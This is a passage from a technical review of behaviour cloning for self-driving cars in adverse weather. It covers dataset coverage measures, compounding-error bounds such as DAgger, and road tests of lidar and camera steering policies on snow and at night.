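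Separate shares also don't show how often conditions occur together. Maanpää and colleagues report that 52% of their data is from winter conditions and 25% from gravel roads. The overlap could be anything from almost nothing to 25% of the data, or 7 hours. If the two were unrelated, it would be 13%, or 3.6 hours. The shares alone don't establish that the two occur together at all, but the team held back for testing a five-minute drive on a gravel road completely covered in snow.

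By the same calculation, even a much larger dataset contains little driving in rare combinations of conditions. Fog makes up 0.1% of BDD100K, or a little over an hour. If 40% of that was recorded at night, as in the dataset as a whole, BDD100K has about 27 minutes of foggy night driving across all road types.

### Condition cells

A condition cell is one combination of weather, road surface, light and road type, such as snowfall on packed snow at night on a rural road. Engineers can list the cells and count the minutes in each. As an example, take these categories:

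- five kinds of weather: clear, light rain, heavy rain, snowfall and fog
- four surfaces: dry, wet, packed snow and ice
- three light levels: day, twilight and night
- four road types: motorway, paved rural road, gravel road and town street

The four variables make 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells. If the 28 hours of the Finnish set were spread evenly, each cell would have 7 minutes, which is 4,200 frames at the dataset's ten frames per second and about 6.6 km of road at its average speed. Real recordings are very uneven, so a few cells have hours of driving and many have none.

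Some cells are impossible or nearly so. An open road does not stay dry for long in heavy rain, and excluding that pair removes 12 cells, one for each combination of light and road type. The remaining 228 cells would get 7.4 minutes each. Engineers must be careful about what they exclude, because some unlikely combinations are real and dangerous. Rain on ice, which could be mistaken for an error in the list, occurs when freezing rain falls.

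In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) planned a dataset covering 25 combinations of route and conditions. They paired each of four types of route with fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, and added good light on the campus route. After they removed irrelevant driving and reduced the recordings to two samples per second, about 25 minutes of highway driving remained, an average of roughly 4 minutes for each of the six conditions. They listed weather and light as alternatives, so no combination covers snow in the dark.

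Their results suggest why combinations matter. The group tested YOLOv8, a standard object detector, on 30 images from each cell, using a score that falls with missed objects, false detections and inaccurate boxes. On the highway, the score fell from 34.9% in direct sunlight to 16.8% in fog, but on the rural route it rose from 48.8% to 53.1%. An average for fog would have hidden the poor highway result. The scores are imprecise because each cell had only 30 images, and they measure object detection rather than steering.

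The main weakness of cells is that engineers choose the categories. A cell for snowfall on packed snow can include recordings with clear wheel tracks and recordings with none, and a driver will take a different line in each case. Splitting every cell into "tracks" and "no tracks" doubles the number of cells to 480 and halves the average amount of data in each. Counting filled cells also gives a common condition the same weight as one a driver might meet once in ten years.

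### Pairs and triples of conditions

Combinatorial coverage, or k-way coverage, reduces the number of combinations to check. It comes from software testing, where many faults appear only when two or three particular settings occur together. Instead of asking for every complete cell, engineers ask whether the recordings contain every possible combination of any k factors. In formula form,

k-way coverage = combinations of k values that occur in the recordings / combinations of k values that are possible

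With k = 2, the 240-cell example has 95 pairs: 20 of weather and surface, 15 of weather and light, 20 of weather and road type, 12 of surface and light, 16 of surface and road type, and 12 of light and road type. One drive at night on a wet motorway in light rain covers six of them. If every pair were possible, 20 well-chosen drives could cover all 95, although they would fill only 20 of the 240 cells. With k = 3, there are 248 triples, and covering them takes at least 80 drives.

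This gives a test team a manageable list of what to record next, and a gap such as "fog on gravel" is easier to act on than a list of 200 empty cells. But problems can involve more than k factors. Glare from a wet road, for instance, depends on the water, the height of the sun and the car's heading. Recordings could cover every pair of the conditions that cause glare without containing any glare, if they included wet roads with a low sun behind the car, wet roads towards the sun at midday, and dry roads towards a low sun.

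A combination also counts as present if it appears in a single frame. Engineers can correct this by requiring a minimum, for example ten minutes from at least three different days, but they cannot work out from the formula how much a policy needs in order to learn.

### Distance in feature space

Another approach does without weather categories. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, in which similar images should have similar values. Let φ(x) be the features of a new image x and xᵢ the i-th recorded image. The distance to the closest recording is

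d(x) = minᵢ ‖ φ(x) − φ(xᵢ) ‖

A team can drive a new route, calculate the distance d for each image, and look for stretches where it is large. In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues write that coverage is not a matter of accumulating more frames. They suggest scoring a driving situation by a weighted sum of its danger, the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the existing training data. A situation's score falls once the model has learned it.

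Feature distance can reveal gaps in coverage that nobody thought to name. The new fencing and banners that caused problems for PilotNet in Las Vegas would not appear in any list of weather conditions, but they could produce unusual features. Near-duplicate images also don't distort the measure much, because a second image of almost the same scene hardly reduces the distance between the recordings and an unfamiliar scene.

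The result depends on the network that calculates the features. A network trained to recognise cars in all weather may produce similar features for a car on asphalt and a car on snow, which makes snow look better covered than it is. Another network's features may change a lot when the camera changes, even if the weather is much the same. The distances have no natural unit, so engineers also have to choose a threshold, and they can justify one only by checking how the policy drives at different distances.

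A small distance between camera images can hide a difference that matters for steering. Tampuu and colleagues found that shifting the image crop one pixel to the left or right noticeably biased how their car drove. Clear ice is a harder case when it looks almost the same as wet asphalt on camera, because any distance based on the images will be close to zero. Road surface labels, or a mismatch between the steering angle and the car's path, could reveal the difference.

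### One snowstorm, thousands of frames

All of these measures can overstate coverage if they count frames as separate pieces of evidence. At 60 km/h a car moves 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second. Gohari and colleagues call frames that far apart nearly identical, so they kept only two per second. Dropping frames removes near-duplicates, but the remaining frames still come from the same drive, with the same snow, cloud cover and driver.

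Ten minutes of driving in a snowstorm, recorded at ten frames per second, produces 6,000 frames. These may include dozens of bends, and so dozens of fairly separate examples of steering, but they are only one sample of snowstorms. Another storm might bring wetter snow that sticks to the lens, arrive at night, or cover the wheel tracks as fast as traffic makes them.

Statisticians use a standard formula for samples that come in groups. If a group has m members and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, the group is worth about

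m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.5, the 6,000 frames are worth about 2. Recording for an hour instead of ten minutes gives 36,000 frames, which are also worth about 2, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten minutes in each of ten separate storms would be worth about 20. The correlation depends on the question. It is high for the look of the snow and lower for the steering angle, which changes from bend to bend.

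*DrivIng* (2026), for example, is a German dataset of more than 63,000 annotated frames from an 18 km route, with roughly a third each recorded in daylight, at dusk and at night. A table of these shares would make the dataset look well balanced, but it would not show that the 19,705 night frames all come from one continuous 33-minute run on a single night.

The Estonian training data comes from 45 recordings made on only 11 days, according to their file names. None of those days fell between 15 June and 23 September. Two further recordings, used to measure offline error in winter, started 22 minutes apart on the afternoon of 28 January 2022. They cover the same road in opposite directions, so they show the bends from different views but hardly differ in snow conditions.

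BDD100K is much less concentrated. Its clips come from more than 50,000 rides, at most two per ride on average, so its roughly 7,800 snowy clips probably involve thousands of rides. Many of those rides may have been in the same storms around New York, but they involved different cars, cameras and streets. Counting the dates and places with snow, as well as the frames, would better show how much independent evidence a dataset holds. The dates can't be counted from the fields listed for NVIDIA's public clips, which give the month but not the day.

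## How a gap in the recordings becomes a lane departure

A car can leave its lane in weather that the recordings lack. The network first produces a wrong steering output because the image is unfamiliar. The car then moves off its line, and the next image shows the road from a position and heading that are rare in human driving, so the next output may be worse and the error can grow. If the recordings lack snow, for example, a car drifting across a snowy lane can face unfamiliar weather and an unfamiliar view of the road at the same time.

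### Average error and error in snow

Let p_w be the share of weather w in the recordings and q_w its share in the driving that the policy will do. Let r_w be the policy's error rate in that weather, meaning the probability that its output for a frame is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance. Then

error on the recordings = Σ p_w × r_w

deployed risk = Σ q_w × r_w

where both sums run over all kinds of weather. Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by p_w gives

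deployed risk = Σ (q_w / p_w) × p_w × r_w ≤ max(q_w / p_w) × error on the recordings

The inequality holds because no term p_w × r_w is negative, so replacing every ratio with the largest one cannot make the sum smaller.

Suppose snow makes up 1% of the recordings and 30% of the driving after deployment, and the average error on the recordings is 0.001, or one frame in 1,000. Snow contributes 0.01 × r_snow to that average, so r_snow can be as high as 0.1 if the policy makes no errors in other weather. The deployed risk is then 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03, which equals the bound, 30 × 0.001. At ten frames per second, an engineer who looks only at the average would expect one wrong output every 100 seconds, but in snow there would be one every second.

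This is the worst case. A policy with the same average error but an equal error rate in all weather would have a deployed risk of 0.001. Engineers can tell the two policies apart by calculating the error for snow separately.

The bound also assumes that r_w is the same in the recordings and on the road, which may be false if "snow" is too broad a category. Suppose snow without wheel tracks makes up 0.1% of the recordings but 15% of the driving. The ratio for this finer category is 150, and an average error of 0.001 is compatible with a wrong output in every frame of it. Finer categories make the assumption more realistic but usually weaken the guarantee.

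### Weather with no recordings

When p_w is zero, the ratio q_w / p_w has no finite value, so the bound no longer applies. The error rate in that weather could then be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the average error on the recordings.

The policy may still steer well on images unlike the recorded ones, but engineers can predict this only with an extra assumption that connects the two. They could assume, for instance, that both the correct steering and the network's output depend only on the positions of the road edges, and that the recordings contain a similar range of positions. Falling snow would then make no difference as long as the network could still locate the edges. The assumption fails when snow covers the edges, or when drivers leave the lane centre to follow wheel tracks.

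Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar images require similar steering. Let d(x) again be the feature distance to the nearest recorded image, eᵢ the policy's error on that recorded image, and a*(x) the correct action. If the policy's output changes by at most L_π per unit of distance, and the correct action by at most L*, then

|π(x) − a*(x)| ≤ eᵢ + (L_π + L*) × d(x)

Engineers can estimate L_π by altering images and watching the network's output. They cannot estimate L* for snow unless they know how to steer in snow, which the recordings don't show. For clear ice that looks like wet asphalt, L* might be so large that the bound is useless.

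### Cues that work only in recorded weather

Minimising the training error does not determine which parts of an image a network uses. Suppose that two cues indicate how far the car is from the best line: the lane markings, with value m, and the boundary between dark asphalt and bright verge, with value v. The network estimates the distance as

α × m + (1 − α) × v

On dry roads m and v are equal, so every value of α gives the same training error. In snow, a ploughed bank may shift the apparent boundary by 40 cm. A network that uses only the markings (α = 1) is then still correct as long as some of them show through, but one with α = 0.5 is wrong by 20 cm, and one that uses only the apparent boundary (α = 0) is wrong by 40 cm.

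A small amount of snow in the recordings may not change this much. If snow appears in 1% of frames, relying entirely on the verge adds 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016 m² to the average squared error. If drivers' ordinary wandering scatters the labels by 20 cm around the best line, the error is already at least 0.2² = 0.04 m². The wrong cue therefore increases it by at most 4%, which engineers could easily overlook.

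Causal confusion occurs when a network relies on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but is not the reason for it. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear example in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's exact map and the positions of all other road users. It drove in one town and in four kinds of weather: clear noon, noon after rain, heavy rain at noon and clear sunset. The team trained networks on up to 100 hours of this driving, then tested them in closed loop. Some tests used a second town and two new kinds of weather, soft rain at sunset and sunset after rain.

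The networks controlled speed as well as steering, and some stopped and never started again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. At ten frames per second, a 30-second wait at a red light yields 300 frames in which the car is stationary and the driver does not accelerate, followed by only a few in which it pulls away. A network that outputs "stay still" whenever its speed input is zero will be right in about 99% of those frames. Once the car has stopped for any reason, that output keeps its speed at zero.

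More recordings of the same kind made the problem worse. On empty roads in the new town and new weather, a network trained on 10 hours of recordings reached its goal in 91% of trials, and one trained on 100 hours in 55%. Trials that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%, while collisions fell slightly. The success rate declined only when both the town and the weather were new. It did not change with new weather alone, and it rose a little with a new town alone. Chance in training probably does not explain most of the decline, since the success rate of such networks on empty roads varied by only about 4% across twelve training runs.

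Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to dataset bias. The extra 90 hours contained more of the most common behaviour in the same town but little more variety. The network with more data drove through fewer red lights in the recorded town and weather (27% instead of 47%), but more in the new town and weather (78% instead of 64%). But when the team left out pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the networks trained on 100 hours generally did best, though still worse than pre-trained networks with less data.

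Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image raised its success rate on empty roads in the new town and weather from 66% to 90%. This supports the causal explanation, because the extra task trains the network to extract visual evidence of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead, so it depends less on the speed input.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about lane keeping in snow, because the inertia problem concerns the accelerator and the simulated weather had no snow or fog. But steering networks can also take shortcuts. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) found in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* that models of highway driving came to rely too heavily on their own previous action when they received it as an input. On a smooth road, copying the last steering angle gives a low offline error, but a car that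 does so does not turn for the next bend. Replacing the previous action with random noise early in training did not solve the problem, so the team removed that input. DAVE's apparent tendency to drive towards a low sun may have been another shortcut, one that depended directly on the weather.

### From a small steering error to the lane edge

A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has (3.5 − 1.85) / 2 = 0.825 metres to spare on each side. If its heading is wrong by 1 degree at 20 m/s (72 km/h), it moves sideways at

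20 × sin 1° = 0.35 m/s

and uses up the 0.825 metres in about 2.4 seconds, after 47 metres of road. At ten frames per second the policy has about 24 chances to correct the heading first.

A constant error in the curvature of the car's path is harder to tolerate, because the heading error keeps growing. If the curvature is wrong by Δ, the car is ½ × Δ × s² metres off its line after s metres. If a network makes the 0.001 error from the PilotNet example in every frame, the car reaches the lane edge after about 41 metres, or 2 seconds at the same speed.

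Whether a steering error repeats in the same direction matters as much as its size. An error to the left in one frame and an error to the right in the next largely cancel out. In unfamiliar weather, an error is more likely to persist because the snowbank or reflection that causes it is still there in the next frame.

How far the car drifts also depends on how well the policy corrects its position. In a simple model, let e be the car's distance from its proper line, b the new drift in each second, and g the fraction of the existing distance that remains after the policy's correction:

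e after one more second = g × e + b

With a drift of b = 0.1 m each second and g = 0.5, the distance settles at b / (1 − g) = 0.2 m, well inside the lane. With the same drift, if the policy detects its position less clearly and g rises to 0.9, the distance approaches 1 m and the car reaches the lane edge after 17 seconds. If the policy corrects in the wrong direction and g is 1.1, the car reaches the edge after 7 seconds and keeps drifting faster.

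Unfamiliar weather can increase both b and g. Off-centre views are especially scarce in rare weather. If 1% of frames are well off centre and 1% are snowy, and the two are unrelated, 0.01% are both. That is about 100 frames in 28 hours of recording at ten frames per second, not counting those that side cameras add.

Kuefler and colleagues describe the same progression on motorways. They report that cloning works well for following another car, where the recordings can cover most situations, but that earlier cloned models were accurate for only a few seconds in more general driving that includes leaving the lane.

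### Why the error can grow with the square of time

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit on how much damage such errors can do. They consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 (good) and 1 (worst). Let ε be the average probability per step that the policy chooses a different action from the human, measured in situations that the human encountered. The total cost J then satisfies

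J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

The derivation starts from the first mistake. Until then the policy has done exactly what the human would have done, so it is in the kind of situation for which engineers measured ε. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error probability at that step. After the mistake the car may be somewhere the human never went, and nothing in the training limits the policy's error there. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, including step t itself, which makes T − t + 1 steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

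Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T × Tε = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of opportunities for a first mistake, and the other from how long its consequences can last.

A ten-second drive at ten steps per second gives T = 100. If ε = 0.001 and each mistake affected only its own step, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average. The bound is much looser, allowing up to 10 extra steps off the road, a tenth of the drive. Over ten minutes, T is 6,000 and the bound is 36,000, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of steps. With the snow error of 0.1 from the earlier example, the bound reaches the number of steps after only ten steps, or one second.

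Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that no smaller bound holds for every problem, because in some tasks the extra cost really does grow with T². A car that can never return after its first mistake behaves this way. Lane keeping is usually more forgiving, and their paper gives a better bound for such cases. Let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations that it encounters itself, then

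J(policy) ≤ J(human) + uTε

The proof compares drives in which the human takes over from the model one step earlier or later. Delaying the takeover by one step adds at most u to the cost, and only if the human and the model would have acted differently at that step. If a driver needs two seconds, or 20 steps, to bring the car back, u is at most about 20. Over a ten-minute drive of 6,000 steps with ε = 0.0001, the extra cost is then at most 20 × 6,000 × 0.0001 = 12 steps, whereas the T²ε bound gives 3,600.

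However, the two formulas use different values of ε. In the bound with T², ε is the error on the human's recordings. For the bound with u, engineers have to measure the error while the policy drives, and it can be high even when the error on recordings is low. On a slippery road, u also increases because even a good driver needs longer to recover and may not recover at all.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to reduce the policy's error in the situations that it reaches by its own steering. The procedure has four steps:

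1. A human drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and a computer records what it encounters.
3. The human supplies the correct action for each recorded situation.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

When the policy drifts towards the verge, the next round of training includes views from near the verge along with the human's correction. The human may share control in the early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in useless situations.

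The team tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a steering mistake can make the kart fall off. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a linear policy steered it five times per second from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. With ordinary cloning, more laps by the human player did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap, about 1,000 examples, per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it did not fall at all. The results suggest that the main problem was the lack of recoveries in the recordings, since cloning used the same kind of policy and also received more data.

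DAgger's formal guarantee is that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε_N, where ε_N is the error of the single best policy on all the situations collected. If blowing snow hides the road so well that no policy could find it in the image, ε_N stays high and DAgger cannot help. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point and a minimum amount of upward curvature. A neural network's training loss does not generally have this shape, so for current systems the guarantee is better evidence for the idea behind DAgger than for any particular number.

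Using DAgger on a real car means letting an imperfect policy drive it. Ahn, Kim and Park (2022) did this in car parks in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*. Their expert used a mouse to mark a point in the camera image for the car to head for, and a separate controller calculated the steering. The car's speed was proportional to its distance from that point, so it slowed down when the expert or the policy chose a point nearby. A point in an image is probably easier to judge than a steering angle, especially for someone who cannot feel how the car responds. On a public road in a snowstorm, the same procedure would need a safety driver who could catch each mistake within about two seconds.

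DAgger adds training examples from new positions and headings, but only in the weather in which the team runs it. Ten rounds on dry roads would teach the policy to return from the verge on dry roads, but would add no examples of a verge under snow.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Later theory has shown that growth with T² is not an unavoidable property of behaviour cloning. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise the results for a policy that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training with log loss increases the probability that it gives to the recorded actions. If the human always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost after training on n recorded drives is at most about

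T × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Earlier analyses gave T² / n. Doubling the length of the drive therefore doubles the new bound, where it would have quadrupled the old one.

The improvement comes from considering the drive as a whole. Multiplying the probabilities of all its actions gives the probability of the complete drive, so log loss fits entire drives as well as separate frames. Let δ be the probability that the policy departs from the human's behaviour at any point in the drive. The extra cost is at most Tδ, because a drive's total cost cannot exceed T. Adding up the errors at each step gives δ ≤ Tε, so the bound is again T²ε. But longer recorded drives also contain more examples, and if the same network steers at every step, ε can fall as T grows. If ε falls in proportion to 1/T, the bound on δ stays constant and the bound on the extra cost grows linearly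 with T instead of quadratically.

The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the human's behaviour. It is also weaker if the human sometimes acts differently in the same situation, for example because they can feel ice that the camera does not show. The bound is then proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

### Steering is a continuous action

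These proofs treat each action as either right or wrong, which works for choosing a word or a chess move. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a network will almost never match the driver's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the probability of an inexact output stays at 1. This means ε = 1, which makes the older bounds useless. Engineers can count small errors as correct, but those errors still affect where the car goes.

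The paper proves that small errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. For some of these systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy when executed for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130. Adding the same random noise everywhere does not help.

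A simplified example from the paper explains why. Let x be the deviation from the correct state, u the policy's action and ξ either +1 or −1:

next x = ξ × ρ × x + u

The learner is given that ρ is greater than 1, but not the value of ξ. If the policy's correction is u = kx, each step multiplies the deviation x by ρ + k when ξ is +1, and by k − ρ when ξ is −1. With ρ = 1.05, choosing k = −1.05 removes the deviation completely in the first case but more than doubles its size at every step in the second. No value of k shrinks the deviation in both cases. The learner can't infer ξ from the recordings, because a good driver rarely lets x differ from zero.

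Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a system built to be difficult in this way. As training continued, the error of ordinary cloning with squared error fell on held-out recordings but rose in closed loop. Even random actions did better than the trained policies, because the system was stable if left alone. Diffusion policies, which produce actions from random noise much as Alpamayo does, did better than ordinary cloning, and so did policies that carried out four or eight actions before observing the state again. They also prove that if a system is unstable without control, the error of any method that learns only from recordings can grow as fast as 2^T.

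A policy that outputs a short path could also use action chunking, by following several steps of the path before predicting again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a policy that chooses each action from an earlier state reduces compounding errors by the same amount, without making fewer decisions. This delay is a drawback in a car, which at 20 m/s covers 16 metres during eight actions at ten per second. If the car slides in that distance, the policy cannot respond. The controller that follows the path also affects how much cloning errors grow. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) treats the strength of the controller's corrections as one of the factors that determine this growth.

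Dividing the steering range into separate values, as ALVINN did with its 45 directions, makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding adds an error. Cao and Xie prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with T, for example in proportion to T or T², if the system is stable and the policy's probabilities change gradually from one state to the next.

### Which assumptions lane keeping meets

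Lane keeping only loosely matches the conditions for the exponential results. The stable systems in those proofs return to their course without any control. A car with its wheel held straight does not return to the lane centre, but on a straight road with good grip its deviation grows linearly with time, not exponentially. Engineers also know which way a car turns when the steering wheel moves left, so the uncertainty about ξ does not arise in that form. But they may not know how strongly the car will respond on ice. Once a car starts to spin, its motion can be unstable, and a correction that is right on asphalt may be too weak, too strong or too late.

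The paper by Simchowitz and colleagues also contains a positive result, and lane keeping comes closer to meeting its conditions. If the human's control is stable and smooth, the policy is smooth, and the recorded states are spread out enough around the usual course, ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth. The extra cost is then at most a multiple of T times the error on the recordings. Competent drivers do bring a car back smoothly while the tyres have grip. Their recordings are not naturally spread out enough, but side cameras add some of the missing positions, and drivers' wandering in heavy rain may add a few more.

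These proofs also require that the policy has access to the complete state of the system, but a camera provides only part of it. That state includes the car's grip and speed. An image shows grip poorly, and a single image does not show speed directly. Several frames or motion sensors can supply some of this information, but they cannot reveal an icy patch before the car reaches it.

The most important condition for weather is that the policy drives in the same system that was recorded. The bounds with T², with T and with well-spread states all use ε, or its equivalent, measured on drives from the same distribution of situations and with the same response to steering. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for physical systems, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy meets.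 When a car trained only on dry recordings drives onto snow, both the images and the grip change, so none of the guarantees applies. Theory does not predict that the car will leave its lane, but it gives no limit on how soon that might happen.

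## Road tests of learned steering in unfamiliar weather

To find out how a policy steers in weather missing from its training recordings, engineers have to drive the car in that weather and count the interventions. Few teams have done this with a full-size car and published the counts. The two most detailed studies, from Estonia and Finland, tested small networks modelled on PilotNet on the road between March 2020 and May 2022. The Estonian team trained on recordings without snow and then tested the car on snow. In Finland, more than half of the recordings came from winter conditions, but the measured tests took place in sunshine.

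### From autumn to snow on a rally track

Tampuu and colleagues trained their policies on about 460 km of human driving, recorded between May and October 2021, mostly on narrow gravel roads that the World Rally Championship uses. Each policy received either the front camera's image or the lidar's image of distance, echo intensity and ambient infrared light. The team cropped both to the same 90-degree view and 264 by 68 pixels, and used nearly identical networks and training, so that the main difference was the sensor. They did not train on side-camera images or altered images. Training the same network twice can produce policies that drive differently, so they trained three copies for each sensor.

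The test route was a 4.3 km section of another rally track, which the car drove in both directions, for about 8.5 km. The training set contained no recordings from this track, although the team used some to decide when to stop training. The road is difficult even in good weather, and comma.ai's driver-assistance system, which the team rated highly on roads between cities, failed completely there. The safety driver took over by forcing the steering wheel whenever the car seemed to be in danger. The team did not count interventions at junctions or for other traffic.

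The table shows the distance per intervention in metres. A, B and C are the three copies trained for each sensor, so lidar network A and camera network A are different policies.

| Sensor and test session | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, daylight, November 2021 | 4,221 | 4,233 | 2,811 |
| Lidar, snow, February 2022 | 425 | 364 | 226 |
| Lidar moved to the front of the roof, May 2022 | 436 | 481 | 252 |
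| Camera with red and blue swapped, November 2021 | 665 | 744 | 685 |
| Camera with correct colours, May 2022 | 4,232 | 2,091 | 1,199 |

The three lidar policies together needed 7 interventions in 25.3 km in autumn and 75 in 23.8 km on snow, about 11 times as many per kilometre. If interventions occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 5 to 25, so chance alone cannot explain the increase. However, all the snow driving took place in one week on one road, so the interval does not account for differences between kinds of snow.

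The training recordings averaged about 33 km/h, and the car drove the test route at 80% of a human driver's speed. If human drivers averaged about 33 km/h on the test route too, the safety driver had to take over roughly every 40 seconds on snow.

The average distance between the car's path and a human driver's path hardly changed, from 22–25 cm in autumn to 24–28 cm on snow. This average can be low even when the policy fails often, because a safety driver who takes over early prevents large deviations. Steering was much less steady on snow, where the policies' steering commands typically changed at 38–42 degrees per second, compared with 18–23 in autumn.

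### Why forest was easier than open fields

The lidar policies drove reasonably well on snow in the forest and along a stretch with roadside bushes. Most interventions happened where the road ran between open fields. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that the forest offered plenty of distance information, such as the positions of tree trunks.

Their tests of separate lidar channels complicate this explanation. In ordinary November weather, a policy that received only the distance image averaged 76 metres per intervention and struggled even in the forest. A policy with only ambient light averaged 17 metres. The team cut both runs short because the safety driver had to intervene so often. A policy with only echo intensity averaged 4,223 metres, about as good as the policies with all three channels.

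The intensity images may explain the pattern better. In Tampuu and colleagues' comparison of the seasons, the road looks very different in winter, while the vegetation looks surprisingly similar. A policy that had learned to steer partly by the vegetation would therefore keep a useful cue in the forest but lose it between fields, where snow covers the low roadside plants. This would be a case of a network relying on a cue that works only in the recorded weather, but the team did not test which parts of the image their policies used on snow.

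Reduced grip could also have caused some of the interventions. Snow makes both forest roads and open roads slippery, so the contrast between forest and fields suggests that perception was the larger problem. But wind can blow snow across an open road, so grip may have differed too, and the study reports no friction measurements.

### Driving at night

All the training recordings were made in daylight, so night driving was also unfamiliar. Tampuu and colleagues tested lidar network B twice in the dark with dipped headlights. It needed 8 interventions on one run and 3 on the other, or 1,027 and 2,792 metres per intervention. Tampuu and colleagues describe the drop in performance at night as minimal.

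The repeat tests suggest a larger drop. The same network needed 2 interventions on its first daylight run and none on a repeat the next day. Across both daylight and both night runs, it needed 2 interventions in 17.0 km by day and 11 in 16.6 km by night. If darkness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The two night runs also differed considerably, although the policy and the road were the same, so a single run is a poor basis for ranking policies.

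Another lidar policy's training set included two recordings from the test track, one in each direction. The policy needed no interventions by day and one at night. Familiarity with the road may have partly offset the effect of the unfamiliar light, but one run in each condition is not enough to establish this.

Even on the less favourable reading, night is much easier than snow for these policies. One would expect this, because lidar supplies its own light and darkness does not change the road surface.

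### Camera policies and the swapped colours

The camera policies steered off the road immediately, both at night and on snow, so there is no distance per intervention to report. However, a missing setting in the test software had swapped the red and blue channels of every camera image, so the policies were tested with wrong colours as well as in unfamiliar conditions.

The daytime tests in November also had red and blue swapped, but the camera policies averaged 665 to 744 metres per intervention. With correct colours in May, they averaged 1,199 to 4,232 metres. The swap probably made the driving worse, but it did not make the car leave the road at once in ordinary daylight, so darkness and snow must have contributed to the immediate failures. Swapping red and blue also leaves grey and white pixels unchanged, so it should alter a snowy scene less than a green one.

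Tampuu and colleagues expect that correct colours would have made little difference at night or on snow. That is plausible, but they did not repeat either test with the error fixed. Their result is good evidence that these camera policies were fragile, but weaker evidence about how far a camera policy with correct input would get on snow.

It is also hard to say how much better lidar is than a camera. In familiar weather, the three camera policies needed 13 interventions in 25.2 km, and the lidar policies needed 7 in 25.3 km. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four if the sensors were equally good. The camera tests took place in May and the lidar tests in November, and Tampuu and colleagues warn against comparing the values directly.

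On snow, driving a few hundred metres is clearly better than leaving the road immediately, and there is a physical reason to expect lidar to have an advantage. The size of that advantage is unknown because of the colour error. Even the best lidar policy, at 425 metres per intervention, was far from able to drive the snowy road without a safety driver.

### A moved lidar and a shift of one pixel

Before the May tests, the lidar on the Estonian car had been moved from the centre of the roof to the front. The team adjusted the crop of the lidar image to compensate, but the three policies still averaged only 252 to 481 metres per intervention, in good weather similar to that in the training recordings. Networks A and C performed almost the same as on snow, and network B did only somewhat better.

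In these tests, moving the sensor along the roof worsened the policies' driving about as much as snow on the road did. A person who sat a little further forward would hardly notice the difference. The policies had learned from one sensor position, and the team had not added shifted images to the training data, which might have made them less dependent on that position. Their failure on snow may partly reflect a general sensitivity to changes in the input rather than a particular difficulty with winter roads.

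Tampuu and colleagues report that the bias from a one-pixel shift of the crop changed the car's position on the road and made certain bends harder. One pixel covers 90/264 = 0.34 degrees, or about 12 cm at 20 metres. A crop from further left makes the road appear further right, so the policy steers further right. Because the error is in the same direction in every frame, it can accumulate. A difference of a few pixels in height also mattered, but they do not give a distance per intervention for any of these shifts.

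Comparing a policy's driving in two kinds of weather requires keeping the sensors in exactly the same place. A new windscreen or a loose bracket could shift a camera's view by more than a third of a degree between an autumn test and a winter test, and the resulting drop in performance would look like an effect of snow.

Driving slowly can cause a similar problem. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, point out that a driver has to begin turning before a bend, because the car takes time to respond. The distance is

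distance before the bend = delay × speed

A driver at 15 m/s with a total delay of 0.3 seconds starts to turn 4.5 metres early. At 80% of that speed, 3.6 metres would be enough, so a policy that copies the human's timing turns almost a metre too soon. In tests with one-tenth-scale model cars on a 17-metre track, policies trained on fast driving could not drive slowly, and vice versa.

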